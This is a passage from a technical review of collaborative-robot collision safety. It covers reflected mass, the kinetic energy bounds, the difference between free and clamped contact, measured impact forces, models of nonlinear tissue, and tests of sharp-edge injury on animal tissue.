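K_min = ½λ²/m_u = ½m_u v_u²

The energy ½m_u v_u² is therefore the least that the robot can have if the contact point approaches at v_u. Any other joint motion with the same approach speed carries more. The transferred energy ½μv_u² is smaller still, because μ is less than m_u, so:

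½μv_u² ≤ ½m_u v_u² ≤ K

If the robot's kinetic energy K stays below F_max²/2k, the model predicts a force below the limit at every point on the arm and in every direction, provided the person is standing still. A person who moves towards the arm adds to the collision speed, and K does not account for that.

The bound is safe but often very strict. It ignores the recoil of the body part, and that alone reduced the Panda's permitted speed towards a free hand from 1.39 to 0.43 metres per second. It also counts motion that is not directed at the person. For example, the two-link arm with its elbow at a right angle has 2.5 joules when its tip moves along the forearm at one metre per second, even if the only person nearby stands to the side of the path.

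The bound doesn't require a direction, but it still requires a model, because calculating K also involves the inertia matrix. Benzi and colleagues criticise the reflected mass because this matrix is often unavailable or inaccurate. They instead track the energy that the controller adds to the hand's motion. This leaves out the energy of the elbow's motion when an arm with a spare joint swings its elbow while the hand stays still. The equation on which they base the bound also omits gravity, so an unrecorded payload that pulls the arm down could add energy that the controller does not count.

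Averaging the mass over all directions is less strict. Steinecker, Kurdas and colleagues proposed this in *Mean Reflected Mass* (2022), and Zanella and colleagues describe the average as a way to evaluate and improve the robot's posture. It can be calculated without knowing the impact direction, but it does not guarantee that the force stays below the limit. For the two-link arm with its elbow at a right angle, the average over all directions in the plane is √(1 × 5), or about 2.2 kg. A speed limit based on that average would allow a force of just over 400 newtons on a chest in an impact along the forearm, where the mass is 5 kg. The average is suitable for comparing postures or robots, but a speed limit should use the mass in the direction of impact, or an upper bound on that mass.

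### Measuring the mass with a pendulum

In *Notion on the Correct Use of the Robot Effective Mass* (2021), Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues compared the reflected mass with the half-mass rule for two light seven-jointed arms, the KUKA LWR IV+ and the Panda. They also proposed measuring the mass directly with a passive pendulum. In preliminary tests, the reflected mass differed from the measured value by 1.1 to 7.8%. They concluded that the half-mass rule can cause a significant error that affects safety. For an arm like the Panda, a 7.8% error in mass would change the permissible speed by about 3.4% for the chest and 0.4% for the hand, much less than the uncertainty in the force limits.

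*AthenaZero* (Morgan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test in more detail. A pendulum with a 1 kg weight hit two arms from the side at the wrist, at a relative speed of 1.2 metres per second, while a sensor recorded the force throughout the contact. The force summed over time is the impulse, and dividing it by the speed that the arm gains gives the effective mass. One arm, the Franka Research 3, is the Panda's successor. It received an impulse of 0.98 newton-seconds and moved off at 0.30 metres per second, which gives 3.3 kg, compared with 3.6 kg from the reflected-mass formula. The other was the team's own low-inertia robot, for which the test gave 0.83 kg and the formula 0.78 kg. The formula slightly overestimated the effective mass of one arm and slightly underestimated that of the other, so a designer can't count on its errors being on the safe side.

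The half-mass rule is much less accurate for the Franka arm in this posture. The parts beyond its shoulder weigh 11.06 kg, so the rule gives about 5.5 kg, two thirds more than the pendulum measured. Using the measured mass would raise the permissible speed towards a chest from 0.80 to 1.01 metres per second, but towards a free hand only from 1.39 to 1.43.

Both arms were at rest during the test, and their motors were only holding them up against gravity. The pendulum test therefore measured the mass of an arm that is free to give way, which is also what the formula describes. A robot following a programmed path may push back when something disturbs it.

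### What the inertia matrix may leave out

Even an accurate formula gives the wrong force if the inertia matrix is wrong, and payload is the most obvious source of error. Suppose that the 6 kg rod picks up a 2 kg part while the controller is still set for an empty gripper. The mass at the tip is then 4 kg instead of 2. The controller allows 1.28 metres per second towards a chest, and the model predicts 387 newtons at that speed instead of 280. For a free hand, the same mistake raises the force only to 298 newtons. The half-mass rule has the same weakness, because someone has to enter m_L correctly. For a robot that picks up and puts down parts all day, the controller can either update the payload each time or use the mass of the heaviest part throughout.

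The motors also add to the effective mass, though they are easier to overlook. A motor that drives a joint through a gear with a ratio of N to 1 turns N times as fast as the joint, so its rotor, the part that spins, adds N² times its own inertia to the joint. Morgan and colleagues add these terms to the diagonal of the inertia matrix. Their robot's shoulder motors have a gear ratio of only 5 to 1 and add 0.00625 kg·m² at each joint. With a ratio of 80 to 1, the same rotor would add 1.6 kg·m². At a contact point half a metre from the joint, with only that joint free to turn, the rotor's contribution to the effective mass would be 6.4 kg instead of 0.025 kg. Designers normally pair a high gear ratio with a smaller motor, which makes the difference smaller but still large. Morgan and colleagues calculate that rotor inertia more than doubles the effective mass of three commercial arms with gear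 ratios of at least 80 to 1.

The freely available robot models they used for these arms contain the masses of the links but not the rotor inertias or gear ratios, which they had to find elsewhere. A programmer who loads such a model and applies Khatib's formula could therefore get less than half the true effective mass, an error at least as large as the one from forgetting the payload in the rod example. Published figures need checking too, because some leave out the rotors. *SAQIEL* (2024) reports a maximum effective mass of 0.94 kg for an ultra-light, wire-driven arm and compares it with 2.6 kg for a human arm, but the 0.94 kg does not include the rotors.

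Flexible joints can reduce the robot's effective mass at the point of contact. Gears and shafts twist slightly under load, so they act as a stiff spring between the rotor and the link. If an impact ends before that spring has wound up, the rotor hardly slows down and its inertia contributes little to the first peak in force. This is more likely for a hand, where the force peaks after about 4 milliseconds, than for a chest, where it takes about 22. The effective mass then lies between the mass of the links alone and the mass with the rotors included. Including the rotors is the safer choice because, in a collision along one line, the energy of the relative motion is fixed, and the tissue does not have to absorb any energy that goes into twisting the joint. A designer who wants to use a lower mass has to show that the joint is soft enough for the body part in question.

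### Making the arm lighter

A robot can reduce its reflected mass by changing its posture, with no change to its hardware. An arm needs six joints to hold its gripper at a given position and angle. With a seventh, it can swing its elbow without moving the gripper, and each elbow position gives a different reflected mass along u. *Improving the Performance of Biomechanically Safe Velocity Control for Redundant Robots* (Mansfeld, Djellab and colleagues, 2017) uses this freedom to minimise the reflected mass, so that the arm can move faster within the same safety limit. The gain is mainly for impacts to the trunk. The controller has to predict the direction of impact, and the elbow needs room to swing without hitting anyone.

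More joints can help even when they add a lot of mass. Khatib (1997) describes a "reduced effective inertia" property of small arms mounted on larger ones, and *Inertial Properties* states it as a theorem. In any direction, the combined robot's effective mass at the hand is no greater than that of the small arm on a fixed base. An arm on a heavy wheeled cart feels no heavier at the gripper than the same arm bolted to a bench, because the cart adds ways for the gripper to yield without removing any. But the small arm must be able to move in the direction of the push by itself. If its joints are locked, the person meets the full mass of the cart.

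In a third approach, Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi measure the contact force and use the motors to make the arm respond as if it had only a fraction λ of its real mass. (This λ is unrelated to the multiplier and eigenvalues above.) They use the reduced mass λm_R to calculate the permissible speed. In a simulation with a three-link arm, a movement took 2.84 seconds with λ set to 0.5, compared with 3.86 seconds for a conventional controller with the same speed rule. The method assumes error-free force measurements.

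Morgan and colleagues raise an objection that applies to this use of a virtual mass. A controller can respond only after it has measured a contact force, so the arm's physical inertia governs the initial impact. They also cite earlier work in which torque-sensor feedback reduced the motors' apparent inertia by a factor of about four to six at most, with stability guaranteed only for nearly static contact.

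If the formula used half the Panda's mass in this way, the permitted speed towards a chest would rise from 0.80 to 1.10 metres per second. At that speed, the model predicts a force of about 384 newtons if the controller responds too late to reduce it. For a free hand, using half the mass would raise the predicted force only to about 293 newtons.

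## What happens when the body part cannot move away?

A free hand moves off with the robot, which keeps the force down and makes errors in the robot's mass fairly harmless. A hand that lies flat on a bench cannot move off when the arm comes down on it. The bench pushes back, the hand stays still, and the robot comes to rest against it. All of the robot's kinetic energy then goes into the tissue, so the energy balance becomes:

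½m_R v² = F²/2k, so F = v√(m_R k) and v_max = F_max / √(m_R k)

The two-body formula gives the same result if m_H grows without bound, because the reduced mass μ then approaches m_R. Zanella and colleagues recommend this version whenever something holds the body part in place.

When the 5.545 kg Panda hits a held hand, each metre per second of speed produces about 645 newtons of force, compared with 202 for a free hand. The model predicts 896 newtons if the arm hits a held hand at 1.39 metres per second, the permissible speed for a free hand.

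With the 140-newton limit for lasting contact, the permissible speed for a held hand is 0.22 metres per second, less than a sixth of 1.39. Part of the drop comes from the mass and part from the lower force limit. Losing the recoil divides the speed by √(1 + m_R/m_H), which is 3.2 for the hand, and halving the force limit divides it by another two. The balance between these effects depends on the body part (speeds in metres per second):

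| | Free, transient limit | Free, quasi-static limit | Held, transient limit | Held, quasi-static limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Lower arm | 1.32 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Chest | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.38 |

For the chest, nearly all of the reduction comes from the lower limit. A 40 kg chest hardly recoils even when it is free to move, so a wall behind it barely changes the first peak in force.

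The robot's mass also matters more when the hand cannot move. A robot that is 10% heavier than the designer thought should move about 5% more slowly towards a held hand, compared with 0.5% for a free one. The permissible speed for a held hand keeps falling as the robot gets heavier, whereas for a free hand it levels off. With an effective mass of 100 kg, a robot could move towards a held hand at only 0.05 metres per second under the quasi-static limit.

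A small gap between the hand and the bench is enough for the first force peak to be that of a free hand. In the model's free collision at 1.39 metres per second, the hand moves only about 2 mm before the force peaks. But the arm then pushes the hand down onto the bench and traps it there. The controller should therefore treat the hand as held unless it can detect possible clamping, as Thumm and colleagues' controller does, or stop the arm before the gap closes.

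### Type of contact and length of contact

The peak force allowed on a held hand is either 140 or 280 newtons, depending on whether clamping or duration decides the type of contact. Kirschner and colleagues traced this ambiguity to ISO/TS 15066, which uses clamping as the criterion in its opening definitions and adds duration later.

When a robot hits a hand that is held in place and immediately backs off, the contact is quasi-static by the first criterion and transient by the second. Such contacts are common because most collaborative robots react to a collision in some way.

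COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object (measurement of peak pressure)* (2021), a test protocol from a European robot-safety project, includes both criteria in its definitions but in practice uses duration, as DGUV does. The new edition of ISO 10218-2 does not seem to have settled the wording, since IBF Solutions still explains the standard's two types of contact by whether the person is clamped.

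If the force limit depends on how long contact lasts, the Panda may approach a hand that cannot move away at 0.43 metres per second, as long as the force then drops below 140 newtons within half a second. The collision model cannot check that condition because it contains no motors. In the model, the compressed tissue pushes the robot away, and the force returns to zero after about 27 milliseconds. Any lasting force comes from motors that keep pressing. Slowing the arm to 0.22 metres per second therefore does not guarantee that the lasting force stays below 140 newtons, because a slow robot can press harder than that if its motors keep driving it toward a point below the bench.

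Using the mass of a free hand for a held one is a more dangerous misreading. The standard's formula for transient contact includes the 0.6 kg hand, and someone who classes a brief squeeze as transient may use the formula unchanged. Zanella and colleagues point out that the standard changes only the force limit between its two contact types, not the masses. Even with the stricter limit of 140 newtons, the formula gives a speed limit of 0.69 metres per second for a 0.6 kg hand. If the hand is held, the model predicts a force of 448 newtons at that speed.

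### Transferred energy or all of the kinetic energy

Benzi and colleagues limit the robot's total kinetic energy, which amounts to treating every body part as held. If the body part is free, this limit gives a lower permissible speed than a limit on the transferred energy, again by a factor of √(1 + m_R/m_H). For the Panda, it reduces the permissible speed by 69% for a free hand and 49% for a free lower arm, but by only 6% for the chest and 4% for the thigh.

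The total-energy version is therefore stricter than necessary when the body part is much lighter than the robot and has room to recoil, such as a hand reaching across an open space. If the robot can only hit the trunk, the designer loses little by limiting all the kinetic energy, and doesn't have to find out whether the person is standing against a wall.

Zanella and colleagues find the largest gaps between the two energy limits for the neck, hands and arms, and attribute them to low stiffness combined with small effective mass. Stiffness cannot be the reason, because it affects both limits in the same way and cancels in the comparison. The hand is also one of the stiffest parts in the standard's table.

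Limiting kinetic energy also does not, by itself, limit how much energy the motors add after contact. Benzi and colleagues enforce their cap with an energy tank, a running count of the energy that the controller may still give to the robot. When a collision slows the robot, they add the lost energy back to the tank so that task performance does not drop. If the arm is pressing on a hand that cannot move away, the motors can then deliver that energy again while the tissue still holds the energy from the collision. The energy in the tissue may therefore exceed the cap even though the robot's kinetic energy stays below it.

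### How much speed the Panda loses

Zanella and colleagues calculated how much slower a robot must move when it lacks information about the contact. They divided the Panda's workspace into a grid with points 5 cm apart and found joint angles that put the flange, the mounting plate at the end of the arm, at each point, facing down. They calculated the reflected mass in 20 directions at each point. They then compared the average permissible speed for a free body part, based on these reflected masses, with the speeds for the half-mass rule, for a held body part under the quasi-static limit, and for both together.

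The percentages in their table are the share of the reference speed that remains, although the text calls them reductions. Their speeds for the hand and chest are too high, but by the same factor along each row, so the percentages still hold. The table below keeps the percentages and corrects the speeds (in metres per second):

| | Free, reflected mass | Free, half-mass rule | Held, reflected mass | Held, half-mass rule |
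|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 1.54 | 1.39 (90%) | 0.40 (26%) | 0.22 (14%) |
| Lower arm | 1.69 | 1.32 (78%) | 0.62 (37%) | 0.34 (20%) |
| Chest | 1.41 | 0.80 (57%) | 0.69 (49%) | 0.38 (27%) |
| Face | 0.22 | 0.15 (70%) | 0.18 (85%) | 0.10 (47%) |

Knowing that nothing will trap the hand is far more useful than knowing the robot's exact mass. Assuming the hand is held lowers the allowed robot speed by 74%, while using the half-mass rule instead of the exact mass lowers it by 10%. For the chest, the two assumptions lower the speed by about the same amount. Assuming the body part is held lowers the speed least for the face, because the face's force limit is the same whether it is held or free to move.

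Without information about which body part it might hit and whether something is behind that part, a robot has to be limited everywhere to 0.10 metres per second, the speed for a face that cannot move away. Zanella and colleagues conclude that a robot with full information could move more than ten times as fast, and the corrected speeds for the hand and chest support this.

The comparison somewhat favors the well-informed robot, though. The reference speeds correspond to an effective mass of about 1.7 kg, half of what Morgan and colleagues measured with a pendulum on the Panda's successor in one posture. The speeds are also averages over directions and positions, so they would produce too much force in a direction where the arm's effective mass is higher than 1.7 kg. A controller therefore has to use the effective mass for the actual direction.

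### Measured impacts on a held hand

According to Zanella and colleagues, if a designer assumes that the body part cannot move away, the peak force stays below the limit no matter how freely the person can move. Kirschner and colleagues tested speeds calculated this way on four commercial robots. Each robot struck a fixed force gauge that imitates a hand, at two distances from the robot's base, 10 to 20 cm apart. The researchers treated the brief contact as transient, so the force limit was 280 newtons.

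They first calculated the test speeds using the mass of a free hand, which gave 1.25 to 1.29 metres per second. They did not run tests at these speeds because they expected forces above the gauge's 500-newton maximum. They were right not to, since the held-hand formula predicts between about 830 and 1,150 newtons.

For the tests they did run, they treated the hand as immovable. All four robots used the half-mass rule, and the Franka arm (the Panda) had a second test with its reflected mass. The speeds listed in the paper are 8 to 10% below what the formula gives for these inputs. The model's prediction at the tested speeds is therefore not 280 newtons but about 255:

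| Robot and effective mass | Speed (m/s) | Predicted force (N) | Measured, nearer the base (N) | Measured, farther out (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR10e, 10.87 kg | 0.28 | 253 | 316 | 230 |
| Franka, 5.54 kg | 0.40 | 258 | 289 | 228 |
| KUKA LWR iiwa 14, 6.75 kg | 0.36 | 256 | 368 | 279 |
| Techman TM5, 11.35 kg | 0.28 | 258 | 427 | 292 |
| Franka, reflected mass of 2.9 kg | 0.55 | 257 | 413 | 347 |

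Every robot exceeded the 280-newton limit at the nearer position, even though it was moving more slowly than the formula allows. The Techman arm exceeded the limit by 147 newtons and the Franka arm, in its faster test, by 133. The paper's text also lists the UR10e as more than 100 newtons over, but its table shows an excess of only 36. At the farther position, three of the four robots stayed below the limit with the half-mass rule.

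The Franka arm did worse with its reflected mass, which should have been a better estimate than the half-mass rule's. The reflected mass is about half as large, so the formula allowed a higher speed, and the force rose well above the limit at both positions. The half-mass rule's extra 2.6 kg had apparently compensated for something the model leaves out. Improving only the mass estimate can therefore make a robot less safe around a hand that is held in place.

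Kirschner and colleagues conclude that designers should measure impact forces on the hand rather than estimate them with the formula. They needed about 0.87 hours to find a compliant speed for one position and one body part, and most of that time was preparation. Three contact points and two body parts would take over five hours, and an installer would have to repeat the work after each change to the cell. They consider this uneconomical for workplaces that change often, the kind collaborative robots are meant for.

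### Mapping the force across the workspace

An installer can reduce the number of tests by measuring at a few positions and fitting a formula to the results. Svarny and colleagues used this method on a UR10e and a KUKA LBR iiwa in a study of 934 impacts. The robots moved straight down onto a gauge with the stiffness of a hand, at 0.20 to 0.40 metres per second. At the same speed, the force in one part of the workspace could be more than twice that in another.

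An earlier map by Schlotzhauer and colleagues used only speed and distance from the base. Svarny and colleagues added height. They began with 19 candidate terms and removed those that contributed little, which left this map for the UR10e:

ln F = 6.2990 + 3.3761v − 1.1050d − 1.3066d² − 1.5258dh − 6.6954h² + 4.0919d²v − 6.0090dv² + 8.5207dh²

F is the peak force in newtons, v the downward speed in metres per second, d the horizontal distance from the base axis in metres, and h the height above the base in metres. The coefficients describe one robot with one set of safety settings and have no physical meaning on their own.

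At 0.25 metres per second, the map gives 465 newtons close to the base and low down (d = 0.52, h = 0.14), but 175 newtons far out and high up (d = 0.89, h = 0.46). The standard's formula, with an effective mass of 15 kg, predicts 265 newtons at both places, which is 200 newtons too low at the first and 90 too high at the second. A single speed for the whole workspace would therefore be dangerous near the base and needlessly slow farther out.

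The researchers fitted the map to nine positions and three speeds, then tested it on other positions and speeds. It underestimated the UR10e's force by at most 3.6% and overestimated it by at most 6.4%. For the KUKA arm with the looser of two safety settings, the largest errors were about 9% in each direction. The researchers suggest adding 10% to every prediction before using a map to choose a speed, which would have covered all of these underestimates.

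In one of their examples, a task 0.8 metres from the base and 0.4 metres above it, they judge 0.36 metres per second safe for the UR10e. They call this almost three times the 0.13 that the standard's formula allows, but most of the gain comes from using different force limits, 140 newtons for the formula and 280 for the map. With 280 newtons in both cases, the formula allows 0.26, so the map itself adds a little under 40%. The recommended 10% margin reduces the map's speed to about 0.32.

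Svarny and colleagues justify the higher limit by what the robot did after the first force peak. The UR10e bounced back from the gauge every time, so the contact was brief even though a real hand could not have moved away. The KUKA arm kept oscillating against the gauge, so they would limit it to 140 newtons. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* treats such oscillation as a separate type of collision from free impact and clamping, and the standard has no category for it. The manufacturer's software produces the bounce, so an installer who relies on it should probably test it again after an update.

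A map is also unreliable outside the range of its data. For the same task under the 140-newton limit, Svarny and colleagues give a speed of 0.16 metres per second, but they tested nothing slower than 0.20. At that position, their formula still gives 61 newtons at zero speed. They do not expect their maps to apply to other robots, or even to other contact points, directions or joint positions on the same robot.

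### Why the measured forces differ from the model

Posture explains part of the mismatch because it changes the reflected mass, and in constrained contact the force rises with the square root of that mass. Kirschner and colleagues measured higher forces nearer the base for all four robots, the same trend that Svarny and colleagues found.

But some of the forces are probably too large for posture alone to explain. If inertia alone had caused the Techman arm's 427 newtons at 0.28 metres per second, its effective mass would have been 31 kg, while the whole robot weighs about 22 kg. For the UR10e, the highest force above corresponds to an effective mass of 46 kg, although only about 30 kg of the robot moves. These figures make it likely that something else added to the force, but they do not prove it, because an effective mass can exceed the weight of the arm, especially if the joints have high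 gear ratios.

The measuring device is a less likely cause. According to COVR's protocol, it is usually a plunger that slides on guides and presses a spring against a force sensor, with a soft pad on top. The tester mounts it on a support at least 20 times as stiff as the spring. A support that only just meets this requirement would lower the reading by about 2%. The pad also lowers the force by compressing, though its damping and the plunger's mass may add a little at first contact. These effects seem unlikely to turn 258 newtons into 427.

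The robot's motors may add to the force on a body part that cannot move away. *Modeling the Contact Force in Constrained Human–Robot Collisions* (Herbster, Behrens and Elkmann, 2023) describes how this happens before the robot detects the collision. The controller treats the contact as a disturbance and drives the motors harder to keep the arm at its planned speed, until the force or torque passes the safety threshold and triggers an emergency stop.

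A small change to the energy balance shows how much this push can matter. Suppose the motors hold the speed at v until the tissue force reaches F₁, and from then on neither push nor brake. At that moment the tissue already holds F₁²/2k, and the arm still has all of its kinetic energy, ½m_R v². The tissue has to take up both, so the peak force is:

F = √(F₁² + m_R k v²)

If F₁ is 100 newtons, the Panda at 0.22 metres per second exerts 172 newtons on a held hand instead of 140. Detection delay raises F₁ because the arm keeps moving at full speed until the controller reacts. At 0.4 metres per second, each millisecond of delay adds 30 newtons to F₁. Once the controller reacts, strong braking would lower the peak force, and continued pushing would raise it.

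This formula can account for the Franka results. If the reflected mass of 2.9 kg was right at both positions, the measured forces are consistent with the motors holding the arm's speed for roughly 4 to 8 milliseconds after first contact. That is a plausible reaction time, though four measurements are too few to show that it is the cause. It would also explain why the half-mass rule did better, since the rule's extra mass raises the predicted force much as the motors' push raises the actual force.

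A more sensitive safety setting may reduce contact force only slightly. Svarny and colleagues tested the KUKA arm with external torque limits of 30 and 10 newton-metres, and the lower limit reduced the forces by only about 5% on average. At 0.7 metres from a joint, these torques correspond to pushes of about 43 and 14 newtons. When an arm moves at 0.3 metres per second into tissue as stiff as a hand, the force rises from the lower value to the higher in little more than a millisecond. Most of the peak force builds up after either threshold is crossed, while the robot reacts and stops.

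The push from the motors also complicates measurements for a free hand. A fixed gauge cannot recoil, so its readings apply to constrained contact. ISO (2023) therefore published a separate specification for measuring contact forces, ISO/PAS 5672. The contents list of its final draft includes one procedure for pinching and crushing and another for impacts, where the tester uses either a gauge that can move or a fixed gauge and a conversion. In the two-body model, the tester converts the fixed gauge's reading by multiplying it by √(m_H/(m_H + m_R)), which is 0.31 for the Panda and a hand. A free-hand force of 280 newtons then corresponds to 896 on the fixed gauge, more than the 500 newtons that the gauges in both studies could take. The tester would have to run the robot more slowly and scale up the result, which assumes that force is proportional to speed. That assumption may not hold if the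 robot's reaction contributes much of the force.

Some researchers include the robot's reaction in the model. In *An extended two-mass model for clamping hazards in human-robot-collaboration*, Byner, Clever and colleagues (2022) extend the standard's model so that the predicted force and the permissible speed depend on how sensitively the robot detects a collision. They validated it with measurements from an ABB CRB15000. To use such a model, a designer needs to know the robot's detection threshold and how it reacts, which manufacturers often do not disclose. Herbster and colleagues tested their own model on several robots, and the results confirmed it for some but not for others. If a robot might trap a hand, a calculated speed is therefore a starting point for tests on that robot.

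## What if tissue is not a linear spring and contact is not a point?

Posture and motors explain part of the gap between the model and the measured forces, but the model also simplifies the person. It uses one stiffness for each body part, however deep the robot presses, and predicts the same force for a flat plate and a sharp corner. A real fingertip is soft at first and stiffens as the robot presses closer to the bone, and a corner can cut it with a force that would be harmless from a flat plate.

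### Tissue that stiffens as it compresses

When a ball presses into a flat elastic surface, the contact begins as a point and widens with depth. Each further millimetre compresses more material than the last, so the force grows faster than the depth. Heinrich Hertz worked out the relation in the 1880s. For a compression δ, it is:

F = Kδ^(3/2)

K depends on the elasticity of the two materials and on the square root of the ball's radius. K has different units from the stiffness k, so a designer can't copy a value from the standard's table into this formula.

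The peak force follows from the same energy balance as for the linear spring. Summing the force over the compression gives a stored energy of (2/5)Kδ^(5/2). At greatest compression this equals the transferred energy:

(2/5)Kδ^(5/2) = ½μv², so δ = (5μv²/4K)^(2/5)

Putting this depth back into Hertz's law gives the peak force:

F = K^(2/5) · (5μv²/4)^(3/5)

The force is now proportional to v^(6/5) instead of v, so doubling the speed multiplies the force by 2.3. The transient multiplier of two, which doubles the force limit, would therefore raise the permissible speed by only 78%, instead of doubling it as in the linear model.

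Suppose that a hand follows Hertz's law, and that a laboratory has chosen a linear stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre because it gives the right force at 0.5 metres per second. For the 5.545 kg Panda and a free hand, the two models then predict:

| Speed (m/s) | Linear spring (N) | Hertz contact (N) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50 | 44 |
| 0.50 | 101 | 101 |
| 1.00 | 202 | 231 |
| 1.39 | 280 | 344 |

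A linear spring overestimates the force below the speed at which its stiffness was fitted, which only makes the robot slower than necessary. Above that speed it underestimates the force, and it gives a permissible speed of 1.39 metres per second when the true value is 1.17. A laboratory can avoid underestimating the force by fitting the stiffness at the highest speed the robot will use.

Hertz's law assumes that the contact is small compared with the two bodies, but a finger has only a few millimetres of soft tissue over bone. Such a thin layer probably stiffens even faster than the law predicts once the robot has compressed most of its thickness.

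### Force that depends on the rate of compression

Hertz's law also assumes that the tissue returns all the energy it stores. Hunt and Crossley added damping in 1975, and a common form of their model is:

F = Kδⁿ · [1 + (3/2)(1 − c_r) · δ̇/v]

Here δ̇ is the rate of compression, v is the approach speed at first touch, and n is 3/2 for a ball or 1 for a linear spring. The restitution coefficient c_r is the speed at which the two bodies separate divided by v. A perfect bounce has a c_r of 1, which removes the damping term and leaves Hertz's law.

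With c_r at 0.5, the bracketed term starts at 1.75 and falls to 1 at greatest compression, where δ̇ is zero, so a fast impact meets more resistance at a given depth than a slow press. During the rebound δ̇ is negative, so the tissue pushes back less at each depth than it did during compression, and the lost energy becomes heat.

The damping term is multiplied by δⁿ, so the force starts from zero at first touch, whereas with a simple damper it can jump. Starting from zero is more realistic for a contact that begins as a point.

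This kind of damping changes the peak force little. For n = 1 and c_r = 0.5, solving the equation of motion gives a peak about 4% below that of the undamped spring, although the tissue compresses 18% less. The extra resistance early in the impact nearly offsets the effect of the shallower compression. Slow-pressing tests such as the Mainz study cannot measure the damping term because δ̇ is almost zero throughout.

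### Fitting the models to collisions

In *Modeling Human–Robot Impact Dynamics in Collaborative Applications*, Caneschi, Bottin and Rosati (2026) fitted these formulas to collisions between a KUKA LBR iiwa 14 and a fixed gauge. They changed the gauge's springs and soft pad to imitate five body regions: the skull, face, neck, chest, and back and shoulders. The arm struck it with a flat aluminium disc in four postures and at a range of speeds.

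The best-fitting exponents were between 0.98 and 1.13, and the restitution coefficients were above 0.94. A linear spring with almost no damping therefore described the collisions well, and the fitted stiffnesses were within about 10% of the intended values. But the gauge contains coil springs, which its designers sized to stay linear. The result confirms that the gauge works as intended, but it is weak evidence about whether a living chest or face is linear.

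The researchers also trained machine-learned models on the same data. A support vector machine fits a smooth function to the examples, while a decision tree sorts them through a series of yes-or-no questions and predicts a value for each final group. These were the root-mean-square errors for the peak force:

| Model | Inputs | Error (N) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Greatest compression, stiffness, robot mass, speed | 36.1 |
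| Support vector machine | Greatest compression, stiffness, both masses | 14.4 |
| Decision tree | Greatest compression, stiffness, robot mass | 17.0 |
| Decision tree for use during motion | Speed and three joint angles | 23.4 |

The support vector machine predicted the peak force best, but a decision tree better predicted the force at each moment of the collision, with an error of 12.1 newtons compared with 14.4 for the support vector machine. However, the most accurate models for the peak use the measured maximum compression as an input, which is known only after the collision. With nearly linear springs, multiplying stiffness by that compression already approximates the peak force.

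Only the last model in the table could give a controller advance warning. Its error of 23.4 newtons is about 8% of the 280-newton limit for a chest but more than a third of the 65-newton limit for a face. Its inputs also omit the body part, although the skull's springs were six times as stiff as the chest's. The data cover only four postures, so the joint angles may do little more than identify which one the arm was in, and the study did not test the model on a fifth.

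Caneschi and colleagues give no comparable error for the Hertz or Hunt–Crossley model, so it is unclear how much the learned models improve on them. They conclude that the standard's formula, with the half-mass rule, greatly overestimates peak forces. But they print that formula with an extra factor of √2, which would raise every prediction by 41% if they also used it in their calculations.

### The same force on a smaller area

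A force limit is meaningful only for a given contact area. Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, point out that the standards' force and pressure limits are based on contact areas of at least 1 cm². The same force on a tenth of the area produces ten times the pressure.

The contact area also changes during the impact. In Hertz's model it grows in proportion to the indentation depth, so a faster impact spreads its force over more skin. Doubling the speed multiplies the peak force by 2.3 and the area by 1.7, so the average pressure rises by only about a third. A calculation with a fixed area would give twice the pressure. At the centre of the contact, the pressure is one and a half times the average.

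The robot's shape matters more. If a designer cuts a rounded corner's radius to a tenth, Hertz's model predicts a 37% lower peak force because the sharper corner sinks in more easily. The sharper corner would therefore seem safer if we measured only force. But the contact area shrinks by 84%, so the pressure roughly quadruples.

An experiment with a Yaskawa HC10DT shows that assuming the wrong contact area can make the calculated permissible speed far too high. In *Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Additional Padding on the Collaborative Robot*, Schneider, Seizmeir and colleagues drove the arm into a 40 kg pendulum that imitated a shoulder. For the hard edge of a cap on the robot's elbow, they assumed a contact area of 1.05 cm² and calculated a permissible speed of 415 mm/s from the pressure limit. In the test, the edge exceeded the pressure limit at 70 mm/s, and the highest speed that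 passed was 60 mm/s. The two-body model predicts a force of about 57 N at 70 mm/s. That force must have acted on less than a fifth of a square centimetre to reach the limit of 320 N/cm².

### Cutting tests on pig and chicken tissue

Kirschner and colleagues dropped weighted aluminium shapes onto pig dew claws (the small toes behind the hoof) and chicken drumsticks to find out when sharp shapes injure a hand that cannot move away. They ran 351 tests on the claws and 117 on the drumsticks, with masses of 0.5 to 8 kg and speeds of 0.2 to 2 metres per second. The shapes were a wedge with a 90-degree edge, a sheet 1.5 mm thick, and the corner of a tetrahedron, which they call an edge although it is closer to a point.

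On the claws, peak force averaged 498 newtons in impacts where the wedge left only an imprint and 496 newtons in impacts where the corner cut the skin. The same force can therefore dent or cut the skin, depending on the impactor's shape. The forces also varied widely for each shape, with a standard deviation of 391 newtons for cuts from the corner, so force is a poor predictor of injury even when the shape is known.

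Thumm and colleagues use energy limits instead. They take the limits for blunt contact from the standard and those for sharp contact from the animal-tissue tests. The last column below gives the speed at which the Panda's kinetic energy equals the limit for a held hand.

| Shape | Held hand (J) | Free hand (J) | Panda's speed, held hand (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Sheet | 0.11 | 0.9 | 0.20 |
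| Wedge | 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.13 |
| Edge (corner) | 0.02 | 0.375 | 0.085 |

For a held hand, the energy limit for contact with a corner is 0.02 joules, about 1/25 of the limit for blunt contact, so the robot has to move at a fifth of the speed. That limit is also close to the lowest energy in the drop tests, 0.01 joules.

The free-hand column allows a wedge four times as much energy as a blunt surface because the blunt limits are meant to keep contact below the pain threshold, whereas the sharp limits concern visible wounds. A blow can hurt at much lower energy than it takes to cut. A controller that must respect both kinds of limit should therefore never allow a sharp shape more energy than a blunt one.

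The free-hand limits for sharp shapes come from a second set of tests. In *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024) swung a pendulum representing the robot 720 times into a second pendulum carrying a pig's foot. When the second pendulum had the effective mass of a hand and forearm, about 2.6 kg, no shape cut the skin at speeds up to 0.5 metres per second. At 6.4 kg, the effective mass when the whole arm moves with the hand, the corner cut the skin in 17% of collisions in that speed range. As with blunt contact, the risk to a free hand depends on how much of the arm recoils with it.

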